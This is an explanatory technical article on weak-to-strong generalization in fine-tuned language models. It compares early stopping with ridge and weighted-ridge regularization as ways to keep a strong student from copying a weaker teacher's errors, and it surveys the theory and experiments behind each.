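# Explicit regularization versus early stopping for keeping weak-to-strong gains in fine-tuned language models

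## How a student outgrows its teacher and then loses the advantage

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model trained on a less capable model's answers to become more accurate than that model. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the term in 2023 and used the effect to study a problem in AI safety. If AI systems come to exceed human ability, people will have to train them with judgments that are sometimes wrong. In the experiments, a small language model stood in for the fallible humans and a large one for the system they supervise. The large model usually became more accurate than the small one, but with longer training it often lost part of its lead because it learned to reproduce the small model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Engineers can try to prevent this by stopping training early or by restricting what the training can change, and it is far from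 obvious which works better.

A language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adapts the pretrained model to a particular task using labeled examples. In both rounds, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce the loss. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Regularization is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its labels too closely.

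### The experiment and its yardstick

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained three models for every comparison. The teacher is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels (the correct answers). Its predictions on a second set of examples, which it had not trained on, are the weak labels, errors included. The student is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on these weak labels. The ceiling is another copy of the large model fine-tuned on true labels, and it shows what the student could have achieved under perfect supervision. The researchers scored all three models against true labels on a separate test set.

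The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, which let the team vary the weak-strong gap (the difference in size, compute or ability between teacher and student) from slight to very large. The team used three kinds of task: 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions on topics such as sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics; chess puzzles that required finding the best move; and reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

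The weak-to-strong gain is the amount by which the student beats its teacher on true labels. A gain of five points means little without knowing how many points were available, so Burns and colleagues divided it by the distance between teacher and ceiling and named the result the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy)

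In a hypothetical case, the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%, so the student can gain up to 20 points. A student that reaches 72% has gained 12 of them, for a PGR of 60%. If further training lowers its accuracy to 66%, it loses half that gain and its PGR falls to 30%. Its PGR would be zero at 60% accuracy and negative below that.

PGR needs careful interpretation when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling, because small gains in accuracy then produce large gains in PGR. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to teach grade-school mathematics to a 70-billion-parameter one. Their best method raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5%, and its PGR from about 7% to about 120%. These figures imply a gap of only 5.6 points between teacher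 and ceiling, so each extra point of accuracy added about 18 points of PGR. A PGR above 100% means that the student overtook the ceiling, which can happen if its weak labels are clean enough or its training examples are better chosen.

In the original experiments, PGR was positive in almost every setting but varied widely by task. On the language datasets, it stayed above 20% even with very weak teachers and often passed 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was near zero with the smallest teachers and above 40% when the gap between teacher and student was small. In reward modeling, it was only about 10%.

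Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can outperform its teacher because it already has a good internal representation of the task from pretraining, which the weak labels only need to elicit. The research group EleutherAI found positive PGR on 21 language datasets with openly available models, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It explains the gain in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed heuristics than for the truth, but pretraining has left the student with a prior, or initial leaning, that favors the truth. On this reading, the gain lasts only until the evidence overwhelms the prior, and every training step adds weight to the evidence.

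### Imitation without memorizing

In the ordinary sense of overfitting, a model trains on the same examples many times, memorizes their accidental details, and gets worse on new examples. The usual remedy is to train on more data.

Weak labels cause a second kind of overfitting, which more data does not cure. The teacher is a fixed rule that turns questions into answers, so its mistakes follow a pattern that recurs in every new batch of examples. Purely random errors would tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but the student can learn this pattern. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly is a perfect copy of its teacher and has a PGR of zero. It has not memorized any examples, and it would score just as badly on questions it had never seen.

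In the earlier invented example, the teacher gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no test questions right, and the student at its best gets 72. Suppose the student agrees with the teacher on 56 of the teacher's 60 right answers and 24 of its 40 wrong ones. If it then comes to agree with the teacher on every question, it gains 4 correct answers and loses 16, so its accuracy drops back to 60% even as its loss on the weak labels keeps improving. This decline doesn't depend on seeing examples more than once, so it can begin within the first epoch.

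Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, came close to testing the limiting case. They trained language models from scratch to match the next-word probabilities of other models, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Students larger than their teachers could beat them when data was limited, but with enough tokens the student's loss on real text rose again until it matched the teacher's. Their explanation is that a larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes, and once it has seen the teacher's output on enough of the possible inputs, it reproduces that function everywhere. This was pretraining, with far more data than fine-tuning uses, so the result shows where imitation ends up but is little help in predicting how soon a fine-tuned student gets there.

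Both kinds of overfitting turn up side by side in a much smaller system. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, built artificial inputs out of patches, some carrying an easy clue to the correct class, some a hard clue, and some only noise. Their teacher, a linear network, can do no better than guess on inputs with only hard clues, and it reached 85.1% accuracy. Their student, a two-layer network, can in principle learn everything. The outcome turned on the number of weakly labeled examples:

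- With 75 examples the student memorized the noise. It fitted its weak labels perfectly and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy on the test.
- With 2,000 examples accuracy on the training labels again rose first, but test accuracy followed and finished above the teacher's. Close fitting did no harm here.
- With 20,000 examples the order reversed. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% while agreement with the weak labels stayed around the teacher's own accuracy, which means the student was contradicting the labels that were wrong. Continued training then raised the agreement and lowered the test accuracy.

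The third case is the one that resembles weak-to-strong training of language models, and Oh and colleagues propose a mechanism for it. Many inputs contain both an easy clue and a hard one. The teacher labels these correctly thanks to the easy clue, and the student learns the hard clue from them, which is how it overtakes the teacher. Once the student has learned both clues, the correctly labeled examples produce almost no loss and so hardly change the weights. The mislabeled examples still produce a large loss, so they dominate the updates and undo part of what the student had learned. Oh and colleagues proved the early success as a theorem, but they observed the later decline only in experiments and explained it informally. The network they studied is also very different from a language model.

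### The rise and the fall

The original evidence in language models comes from Burns and colleagues, who plotted accuracy over the course of training for reward modeling and a sample of the language datasets. When the gap between teacher and student was small, accuracy on true labels mostly kept rising to the end. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, peaked, and started to drop well before the end of the first epoch. Training past this peak is called overtraining. The reward-modeling runs lasted only one epoch, so memorizing is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

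Comparing the student at its best step with the same student at its last shows how much overtraining hurts performance. Choosing the best step by true labels is called oracle stopping. It is only a yardstick, because anyone with enough true labels to find the peak could have trained on them. On reward modeling, the best step beat the last by about 5 points of PGR. On the language tasks, the difference was about 15 points, and stopping by the weak labels, which requires no true labels, recovered only about a third of it.

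In the invented example, where the teacher and ceiling are 20 points apart, losing 15 points of PGR means losing 3 points of accuracy. Even a smaller loss can matter in reward modeling, where PGR was typically only about 10%, so 5 more points would increase it by half. The loss figures probably understate the typical loss for large gaps, because they pool teacher-student pairs of every gap, including small-gap pairs that hardly declined. They may also overstate losses, because the best point on a jagged curve is partly a lucky measurement. Burns and colleagues warn that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason.

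Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did in the same experiments, which is evidence against reading the curves as showing that bigger students are simply better mimics. A large gap between student and teacher evidently makes the student less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes, but also gives it more to lose when it does start copying them.

Later work has found the same decline in other models. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models to teach larger ones to tell harmless replies from harmful ones. As they increased the number of epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards the teacher's. The largest GPT-2 student lost its entire gain and finished slightly below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. This evidence is harder to interpret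 than the reward-modeling curves because the students trained repeatedly on only about 4,000 weakly labeled examples, so the decline probably came from both memorization and imitation of the teacher.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the student's slow return towards the teacher's level as widely documented, and they limited their 7-billion-parameter students to one epoch to reduce it. They also reproduced both the initial gain and the later decline in a simulation of a very simple model. When the student started out well aligned with the correct solution, as pretraining would leave it, its error fell quickly below the teacher's and then rose slowly over some 2,000 steps. A student that started out poorly aligned never beat the teacher. Their theorem accounts for the initial improvement and for a lower limit on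 the error, but the later rise appears only in the simulation.

### The remedies

One response is to improve the labels. Shi and colleagues had the teacher answer each question ten times and discarded questions where its answers varied too much. This step alone raised the PGR in their grade-school mathematics experiment from about 7% to almost 99%. Bad labels had evidently caused much of the shortfall, though filtering too strictly also removed hard questions that the student needed.

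The other response accepts the weak labels as they are and limits how thoroughly the student can fit them. Burns and colleagues already drew this lesson from their curves, suggesting that better early stopping or better regularization might improve the results substantially. The main candidates are these:

- Early stopping ends training before the loss on the weak labels has converged.
- A ridge penalty adds to the loss a term that grows with the squared size of the weights.
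- Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every training step.
- An anchoring penalty makes it costly for the student to move away from the pretrained model's weights or internal representations.
- Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains only a small correction to each, one with far fewer adjustable numbers than the matrix itself.
- A linear probe freezes the entire model and trains only a linear classifier on its activations, the values that the network computes internally on the way to an answer.

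Each remedy has a setting to choose: the number of steps, the strength of the penalty, or the rank of the correction. Comparing them therefore means finding out which keeps more of the weak-to-strong gain when its setting is right, and which loses least when its setting is wrong. The second question may matter more in practice, because the true labels needed to detect a bad setting are missing.

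## How early stopping filters out the teacher's errors

We can calculate exactly how a student's performance rises and falls during training if its features stay fixed. Features are the numbers a model computes from its input before combining them into an answer. Training then changes only how much each feature counts towards the output, as with a linear probe on a frozen language model. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the exact results below apply to it only by analogy.

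In the standard analysis, the student starts with an output of zero and trains on unlimited inputs labeled by the teacher. Training follows gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become infinitely small. The loss is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

### A separate speed for each direction

The output of either model is a sum of independent patterns, called eigendirections, which depend on the student's features. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, that measures how strongly the features vary along the pattern. Let b be the amount of one pattern in the teacher's output, and c(t) the amount in the student's output after training for time t (in effect, the number of steps multiplied by their size). Gradient flow closes the distance between the two at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue and to the distance that remains:

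dc/dt = −λ(c − b), with c(0) = 0

The eigendirections do not interact, so the equation holds for each one separately. Its solution is the starting point for Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*:

c(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) · b

After time t, the student has copied a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the teacher's signal in an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ. This rule is called a spectral filter. The student learns faster in directions with large eigenvalues because the features vary strongly there, so a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output. The student copies 63% of the signal by time 1 in a direction with λ = 1, but needs until time 100 to copy as much in a direction with λ = 0.01.

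The student learns the same fraction of the teacher's signal, 1 − exp(−λt), whether that signal is right or wrong. If the true amount of a pattern is a and the teacher's amount is b, the student's squared error in that direction is (a − (1 − exp(−λt)) b)². In a fast direction, this soon approaches the teacher's own squared error, (a − b)². In a slow direction where the true amount is zero, the student's error stays close to zero while t is well below 1/λ. Early stopping therefore helps if the truth lies in fast directions and much of the teacher's error lies in slow ones.

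In an invented example, the truth is one unit of a pattern with λ = 1. The teacher outputs 0.9 units of it, along with 0.03 units of each of 100 irrelevant patterns with λ = 0.01. The teacher's squared error is 0.01 in the fast direction plus 0.09 in the slow ones, or 0.10 in total. The student's error depends on when training ends:

| Training time | Copied in the fast direction | Copied in each slow direction | Student's squared error |
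|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student has learned almost none of the teacher's irrelevant patterns, and its error is about a ninth of the teacher's. It has not corrected the teacher's 0.9 to 1, and more training on these labels won't do so. In this example, stopping too early raises the error substantially, while stopping ten times too late still preserves most of the gain. If the truth were instead in the directions the student learns slowly, stopping early would discard correct answers and keep mistakes.

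### Why a small teacher errs in the slow directions

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in one family of models, the teacher's mistakes are distributed this conveniently without relying on luck. The models are two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random units that never change. Training adjusts only the second layer, which adds up the units' outputs. Teacher and student draw their units from the same distribution, but the student has far more of them. Neither is pretrained, so the student's only advantage is its size. The teacher trains on true labels until it is as accurate as its few units allow, so all its remaining error comes from having too few units.

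Each random unit responds to a mixture of patterns. When the teacher combines its units to reproduce the ground truth, its output also includes unwanted patterns, which it has too few units to cancel out. In a very wide student, the irregularities of individual units average out, so the student can learn each pattern at that pattern's own speed.

Medvedev and colleagues use a quantity κ, which they call teacher-student feature alignment. At least a fraction κ of an optimally trained teacher's error lies in the student's slow directions. The student's eigendirections above a chosen cutoff count as fast, and the rest count as slow. If r is the largest ratio of squared slow content to squared fast content among the relevant combinations of the teacher's units, then κ = 1/(1 + r), which is close to 1 when the units contain little of the slow patterns. In the invented example, r is 0.09/0.81,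 or one ninth, so κ is 0.9, matching the 90% of the teacher's error that is slow.

Good alignment pushes the errors outward because a teacher with one unit can only scale its output up or down as a whole. Raising the 0.9 towards 1 would also raise every 0.03, and past a certain point the total error grows. The weaker the unwanted patterns are, the closer the teacher can get to the truth, and the larger their share of the small error that remains.

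The main theorem combines this share with the filter. Let p be the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that contain the truth, q the largest eigenvalue below the cutoff, and T the stopping time. If the truth lies entirely above the cutoff, then

student error ≤ (1 − (1 − q²T²) κ) × teacher error + exp(−pT) / (2 − exp(−pT)) × size of the truth

The first term is what remains of the teacher's error after filtering, and the second accounts for the part of the truth that the student has not yet learned. Both are small only if pT is large while qT is small, which requires a sharp drop in the eigenvalues somewhere beyond the directions that contain the truth. The student's error is then at most about (1 − κ) times the teacher's. In the example at time 5, the bound is 0.014 and the actual error is 0.011.

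A better teacher also has a κ closer to 1, so the student's relative advantage grows as the teacher improves. In the example, 1 − κ equals the teacher's error of 0.1, and an ideal filter would leave the student with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues express such relationships as an exponent, the power of the teacher's error to which the student's error is proportional. They report two cases:

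- For networks with linear units, they prove an exponent of 2, up to logarithmic factors. A curve fitted to their simulations has an exponent of 2.03. On that curve, a teacher with an error of 0.05 produces a student with an error of about 0.0026.
- For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and are common in practice, they prove an exponent of 1.49. The proof assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that the expected error would be the same if the network's patterns behaved like Gaussian random variables. The fitted exponent is 1.85, from simulations with 16 to 256 units in the teacher and 16,384 in the student.

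The proved figures are guarantees, and the researchers expect that the ReLU one can be improved. They also show that no stopping time can beat an exponent of 2 in this setting. When they kept training the simulated students, the errors rose back to the teachers' level. This is unavoidable because the filter 1 − exp(−λt) approaches 1 for every positive eigenvalue λ as training time t grows.

These exponents describe teachers whose error shrinks towards zero as they get wider, which is not typical of weak supervision. Another theorem covers teachers whose error stays constant as the models grow, but it only limits the student's error to 100 times the square of the teacher's. It therefore guarantees a gain only if the teacher's error is below 0.01, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1.

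### How precisely training has to stop

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive formulas for the error of the same kind of student at every stopping time. They split this error into a squared bias, which is the error of the average student over random draws of the teacher's units, and a variance, which comes from the particular draw. Bias falls throughout training and variance rises. Their sum starts at the full size of the true function, falls below the teacher's error, and then rises to it.

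For ReLU networks, the patterns are grouped by polynomial degree, and each additional degree takes roughly d times as long to learn, where d is the number of input dimensions. A teacher with d^α units can represent patterns up to about degree α, and its errors concentrate near that limit. If the true function has a single, lower degree k, the student can stop training at any point after it learns degree k and before it reaches degree α. The exponent is 2 over the first half of this range of degrees, then falls steadily to 1, at which point the student no longer improves on the teacher. This improves on the exponent of 1.49 found by Medvedev and colleagues, though it too depends on a universality assumption, which simulations support.

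Such a window can span several orders of magnitude of training time in a high-dimensional space, so a rough guess at the stopping point may be good enough. But its width depends on how far the teacher's capacity exceeds what the task requires. If the teacher can barely represent the task, the window is narrow and a small mistake in timing does much more harm.

Truths that combine several degrees are harder to handle. Oliveira and Paquette construct one that is almost entirely of degree two, with a tiny component of degree four. The teacher can represent both components, and each alone would allow an exponent of 2. Together they allow only 5/3, because by the time the student has learned the small component, it is also copying the teacher's degree-four errors about the large one. The gain is still substantial, and they prove that a substantial gain exists for every mixture the teacher can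 fully represent. That guarantee doesn't hold when the teacher can't represent part of the truth. In their example of such a case, the best stopping time improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

This last limit is serious for weak-to-strong training, because the hope is that the student knows things the teacher doesn't. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, also find it in linear regression. If the teacher cannot represent something that the student can, the student ends up worse than it would with true labels, however many weak labels it sees. Their students learn by stochastic gradient descent, the noisy step-by-step method used in practice, and see each example once, so the number of examples acts as the stopping time. The same filtering appears, with the student inheriting the teacher's errors in full in the directions it has learned and only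 a small fraction of them elsewhere. In their calculations, the best result came partway through training, and stopping early mattered most when the true signal occupied few directions.

Whether pretrained models meet the conditions for filtering has to be tested empirically. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that kernel regression, a linear method with fixed features, approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models. In their own measurements, which used linear probes on image models, the models that performed better needed fewer directions to retain 90% of their accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that a strong student concentrates the truth in a few directions, but it does not show where a weak teacher's errors fall.

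For language models, the most relevant data come from a 2026 study of pretraining by Yao and colleagues. They froze 154 successive checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and trained a linear layer on top of each using weak labels. During roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the students failed to beat their teacher. A gain then emerged and eventually leveled off. Students did better at checkpoints where a linear probe could read the relevant concept more accurately, and on one harmlessness dataset, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation between Pythia checkpoints. It was also a better predictor than pretraining loss. So pretraining has to make the concept readable from the student's features before any filtering can help. But a concept can also be readable from directions the student learns slowly, so high probe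 accuracy doesn't establish that the student would learn the concept before the teacher's errors.

### When the features change as well

Full fine-tuning alters the features themselves. The eigendirections and their eigenvalues then shift during training, and the simple exponential formula no longer holds.

The students of Oh and colleagues, whose features change during training, learn hard clues that their linear teacher misses, which students in the fixed-feature theory cannot do. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the part of the truth that the teacher misses is uncorrelated with everything it has learned, so its labels contain no information about that part. In the artificial data of Oh and colleagues, hard clues often appear alongside easy ones, so the teacher's labels carry some information about the hard clues.

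The student can lower its loss by learning clues, which recur across examples, or by memorizing noise, which differs in each. The amount of data determines which it does first, and with abundant data it learns the clues first. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point the student agrees with every correct weak label in its training set and disagrees with every wrong one. This corrects the teacher's errors more cleanly than the linear filter does, but the correction is temporary. In their simulations, further training lowered accuracy on new examples to the teacher's level or below.

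With scarce data, the student fits all its weak labels, including the wrong ones, largely by memorizing noise. Whether this does any harm depends on the quantity

n p² h⁴ / (s⁴ d)

where n is the number of weakly labeled examples, p the share of inputs with both kinds of clue, h the strength of the hard clues, s the strength of the noise and d the number of dimensions in each patch of the input. Above a certain constant, the student's error on new examples is close to zero even though it has memorized its training set. Below another constant, a substantial error remains on inputs with only hard clues. With the settings of their simulation the quantity reaches 1 at about 150 examples, which fits the failure they observed with 75 examples and the success with 2,000. Early stopping plays no part in either outcome.

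Medvedev and colleagues call early stopping essential, which holds in their setting because the student has unlimited weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which both models are ridgeless, meaning that they train to convergence with no penalty. When the two models have the same features, the student outperforms its teacher exactly when the number of weak labels falls within an intermediate range. With fewer labels, the student has too little signal to learn from, and with more, it fits the teacher's noise. A limited supply of labels can therefore filter out some of the errors that early stopping would otherwise have to remove.

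Oh and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed some digits to make them hard to recognize, surrounded every digit with noise, and trained each student for 300 epochs. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels and 2.0 points with 1,500, but only 0.7 points with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the decline at 2,500 labels is only suggestive.

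The part of the linear argument that carries over best is that a network learns what is useful before it fits what is wrong. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyze networks that learn their own features from labels with random errors. The networks learn the useful features in a time that does not depend on their width. Serious overfitting begins only after a time proportional to the width, when they also start to lose those features. The analysis relies on an approximation from statistical physics that matches simulations well. But the overfitting it describes is memorization, because the label errors are random and the network sees the same examples repeatedly. A weak teacher's errors are systematic, so a student may well pick them up sooner.

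In the fixed-feature theory, a student cannot lose features. It keeps the fast directions it has learned, and overtraining only adds the teacher's errors in the slow directions, so the student's error rises back to the teacher's but no higher. A student whose features change can also lose abilities, which is one way it could end up worse than its teacher, as students did in some of the simulations by Oh and colleagues.

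For a pretrained student, those abilities may include skills the teacher never had. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a task that depends on an easy direction and a hard one. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining, and it learns the easy one from the teacher's labels. They warn that too much training on those labels can make the student forget the hard direction, though they analyze only a single training step.

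In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that a pretrained two-layer network, trained over many steps, can learn the feature its teacher specializes in while its features for other tasks stay almost intact. They offer this as a theoretical justification for early stopping. In their 10,000-step simulation, the units with a favorable starting point came to align closely with the new feature, while units for the other task barely moved. The student surpasses its teacher by keeping abilities the teacher lacks, not by filtering out the teacher's errors on the feature it is taught. The theorem covers only a run of suitable length and does not establish that a longer run would destroy the other features, so the case for stopping there rests on the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

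## How a ridge penalty filters out the teacher's errors

Suppose a teacher labels a document's sentiment as positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other documents unlabeled. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a student that gives every word its own weight and scores a document by adding up the weights of its words. Training can leave this student with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. The student then matches all the weak labels, so its training loss cannot improve, but it repeats all the teacher's mistakes and can only guess when a document contains neither word.

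Lang and colleagues mention a ridge penalty as one change to training that could prevent this. The penalty grows with the squares of the weights, so it is smaller when the weight is spread over words that tend to appear together than when it is all on one of them. If "incredible" and "wonderful" always appeared together, a weight of 1 on either word would give a penalty of 1, while a weight of ½ on each would give the same predictions with a penalty of ½. A student that relies partly on "wonderful" has some basis for judging documents the rules don't cover.

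Better features can also help. Lang and colleagues trained a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The probe was more accurate than the rules on the documents the rules covered, and it did reasonably well on the rest. Their explanation is that a student that gives similar documents the same label can copy a wrong label only by also mislabeling correctly labeled documents like it.

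### The fraction copied in each direction

The effect of the penalty is easy to calculate under the same assumptions as for early stopping: fixed features, squared loss and unlimited weak labels. Each eigendirection again behaves independently. Let s be its eigenvalue, and let λ now stand for the strength of the penalty. If the teacher's weight in that direction is v and the student's is w, the student minimizes

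s(w − v)² + λw²

The first term is the cost of disagreeing with the teacher, and the second is the penalty. At the minimum, s(w − v) + λw = 0, which gives

w = s/(s + λ) · v

The student therefore copies a fraction s/(s + λ) of the teacher's signal. It copies half where s = λ, more than 90% where s is above 9λ, and less than 10% where s is below λ/9. The formula describes the student after training has converged, so it doesn't include training time.

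In the two-word case, suppose the features for "incredible" and "wonderful" each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One eigendirection is the sum of the two features, with eigenvalue 1.9, and the other is their difference, with eigenvalue 0.1. A teacher with weights of 1 and 0 is an equal mix of the two directions. With λ = 0.1, the student copies 95% of the sum but only 50% of the difference, so its weights are about 0.73 and 0.23. If the true weights are both ½, the teacher's error lies entirely in the difference direction, and the student's squared error is 0.015, compared with 0.05 for the teacher.

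The same calculation applies to the early stopping example above, where the truth was one unit of a pattern with eigenvalue 1. The teacher output 0.9 units of that pattern plus 0.03 units of each of 100 irrelevant patterns with eigenvalue 0.01.

| Penalty λ | Copied in the fast direction | Copied in each slow direction | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 91% | 0.085 |
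| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 0.034 |
| 0.03 | 97% | 25% | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.034 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.303 |

A penalty about three times too large or too small still cuts the teacher's error by two thirds. A penalty of 1 is far too large and makes the student much worse than its teacher. Like early stopping, the ridge filter helps only if the teacher's errors lie mostly in directions with small eigenvalues. Even at the best penalty in the table, the filter shrinks the teacher's value of 0.9 to about 0.87, which is slightly further from the truth.

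### Correcting a poorly tuned teacher

The teacher may itself be trained with ridge regression, in which case its errors depend on its own penalty. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani analyze how this affects the student. The teacher trains with penalty λ_t on n_t examples with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs and labels that are correct apart from random noise with variance σ². It then labels n_s new inputs, and the student trains on those with penalty λ_s. The inputs have the same variance in all directions and the true weights are random, so nothing in the setup favors one direction over another.

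The results depend on the ratios γ_t = d/n_t and γ_s = d/n_s, and are exact in the limit where d and the numbers of examples grow together. Simulations with d = 500 match the results closely. In the conference version of the paper, Moniri and Hassani argue that the inputs need not be Gaussian because only their means and covariances matter.

The best penalty for the teacher is σ²γ_t, which is larger when the labels are noisy or scarce. If the teacher's penalty λ_t is at or above this value, the student can't beat the teacher with any penalty. This is easiest to see with unlimited weak labels, where every direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the student's weights are the teacher's multiplied by 1/(1 + λ_s). The student can then only shrink the teacher's weights. This helps if the teacher's penalty is too small, because noise has inflated the weights. It doesn't help if the teacher's penalty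 is at or above the best value, because the weights are already the right size or too small.

For example, take σ² = 1 and four true labels per dimension, so that the teacher's best penalty is 0.25. Errors are scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1. By the formulas, a teacher with no penalty has an error of 0.333. A student trained on unlimited weak labels from this teacher has a lower error for any penalty between 0 and 1, reaching 0.25 at its best penalty, 1/3. The student removes most of the extra error caused by poor tuning, but a well-tuned teacher would have had an error of 0.236 without a student.

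When weak labels are limited, the student's performance depends on whether the labels outnumber the dimensions. If they do (γ_s < 1), the student is underparameterized. Without a penalty, it would reproduce the teacher exactly, because the teacher's answers contain no fresh noise. If the teacher's penalty is below its optimum, adding any small enough penalty to the student therefore makes the student outperform the teacher.

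An overparameterized student has fewer labels than dimensions (γ_s > 1) and starts from behind. Its inputs span only a fraction 1/γ_s of the space. Without a penalty, it copies the teacher within that part and has zero weight outside it, so its error is a weighted average:

(1/γ_s) × teacher's error + (1 − 1/γ_s) × 1

Any useful teacher has an error below 1, so this average is worse than the teacher's own error. A small penalty removes too little noise to make up the difference, and a very large one removes the signal as well. The student can outperform the teacher only with a penalty between these extremes. If the teacher is too close to its own optimum, it has so little excess noise to remove that no penalty works.

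A window exists when the teacher's penalty falls far enough short of its optimum to outweigh the student's shortage of labels. In symbols, the condition is

(σ²γ_t − λ_t) / √((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) > 1 / (4γ_s − 1 − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s))

This form follows from the formula that Moniri and Hassani derive for the difference between the two errors, but the inequality printed in their theorem is inconsistent with that formula. In the form above, the left side measures how far the teacher's penalty falls below its best value. The right side rises from 1/3, when there are almost as many weak labels as dimensions, towards 1 as the labels become scarcer. One of their simulations used 500 dimensions, 2,000 true labels, 416 weak labels and σ² = 4. The teacher's best penalty is then 1, but the student can outperform the teacher only if the teacher's actual penalty is below about 0.33. No student penalty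 can improve on a teacher whose penalty is 0.5, even though that teacher is poorly tuned.

This handicap depends on all directions being equally important, because a student that misses some of them then loses signal as readily as noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi agree that an overparameterized student loses information, but show that the loss can help when the directions differ in variance. If the variances follow a power law, k^(−α) for the k-th direction, their ridgeless student outperforms its teacher throughout the overparameterized range for α up to 2, and in part of it for larger α. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a ridge regression example where a large enough overparameterized student is certain to outperform its teacher. The student still disagrees with the teacher that trained it, but its expected predictions approach an average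 over possible teachers, which removes errors peculiar to one teacher.

The teacher's tuning also affects how the student's error changes with the amount of true data. An unpenalized teacher has the highest error when it has about as many examples as dimensions, and Moniri and Hassani find that its student's error peaks there too. The best teacher penalty removes the peak, but the student then can't outperform the teacher. An experiment that reports a gain over a poorly regularized teacher may therefore have measured little more than the benefit of regularizing the teacher properly.

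### Penalizing some directions more than others

To beat a well-tuned teacher, the student needs knowledge that the teacher lacks. With random true weights and Gaussian noise, the optimally penalized teacher is already the best predictor anyone could build from its data, so relearning its answers under the same kind of penalty cannot help. Moniri and Hassani therefore consider a student that has learned a potentially useful direction u in pretraining. They represent this knowledge with weighted ridge regression, which replaces the usual penalty on the student's weight vector β with

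λ_s ‖Γ⁻¹β‖², where Γ = I + d·uuᵀ

Here u has length 1 and I is the identity matrix. Γ⁻¹ divides the student's weight along u by 1 + d, so the penalty there is close to zero, while directions at right angles to u get the full penalty. Moniri and Hassani show that this is equivalent to ordinary ridge regression on features that pretraining has stretched along u. The stretching multiplies the eigenvalue along u by (1 + d)², or about 250,000 when d = 500. The fraction s/(s + λ) is then almost 1 along u, so the student can use a strong penalty in every other direction without losing what it learned in pretraining.

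The benefit depends on ζ, the correlation between u and the true weights, which runs from 0 to 1. Moniri and Hassani prove that

student's error − teacher's error = Δ − ζ²Δ_Γ

where Δ is the difference under an ordinary ridge penalty and Δ_Γ is never negative. If pretraining has found a useless direction, ζ is 0 and the student does no worse than with ordinary ridge, because one unpenalized direction among hundreds adds almost no noise.

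A student of this kind can beat even an optimally tuned teacher because the teacher's single penalty is a compromise across directions. If much of the true signal lies along u, the teacher has shrunk its weights too much in that direction and too little in all the others. The student can remove the excess noise in those other directions, though it can't restore the signal the teacher lost along u.

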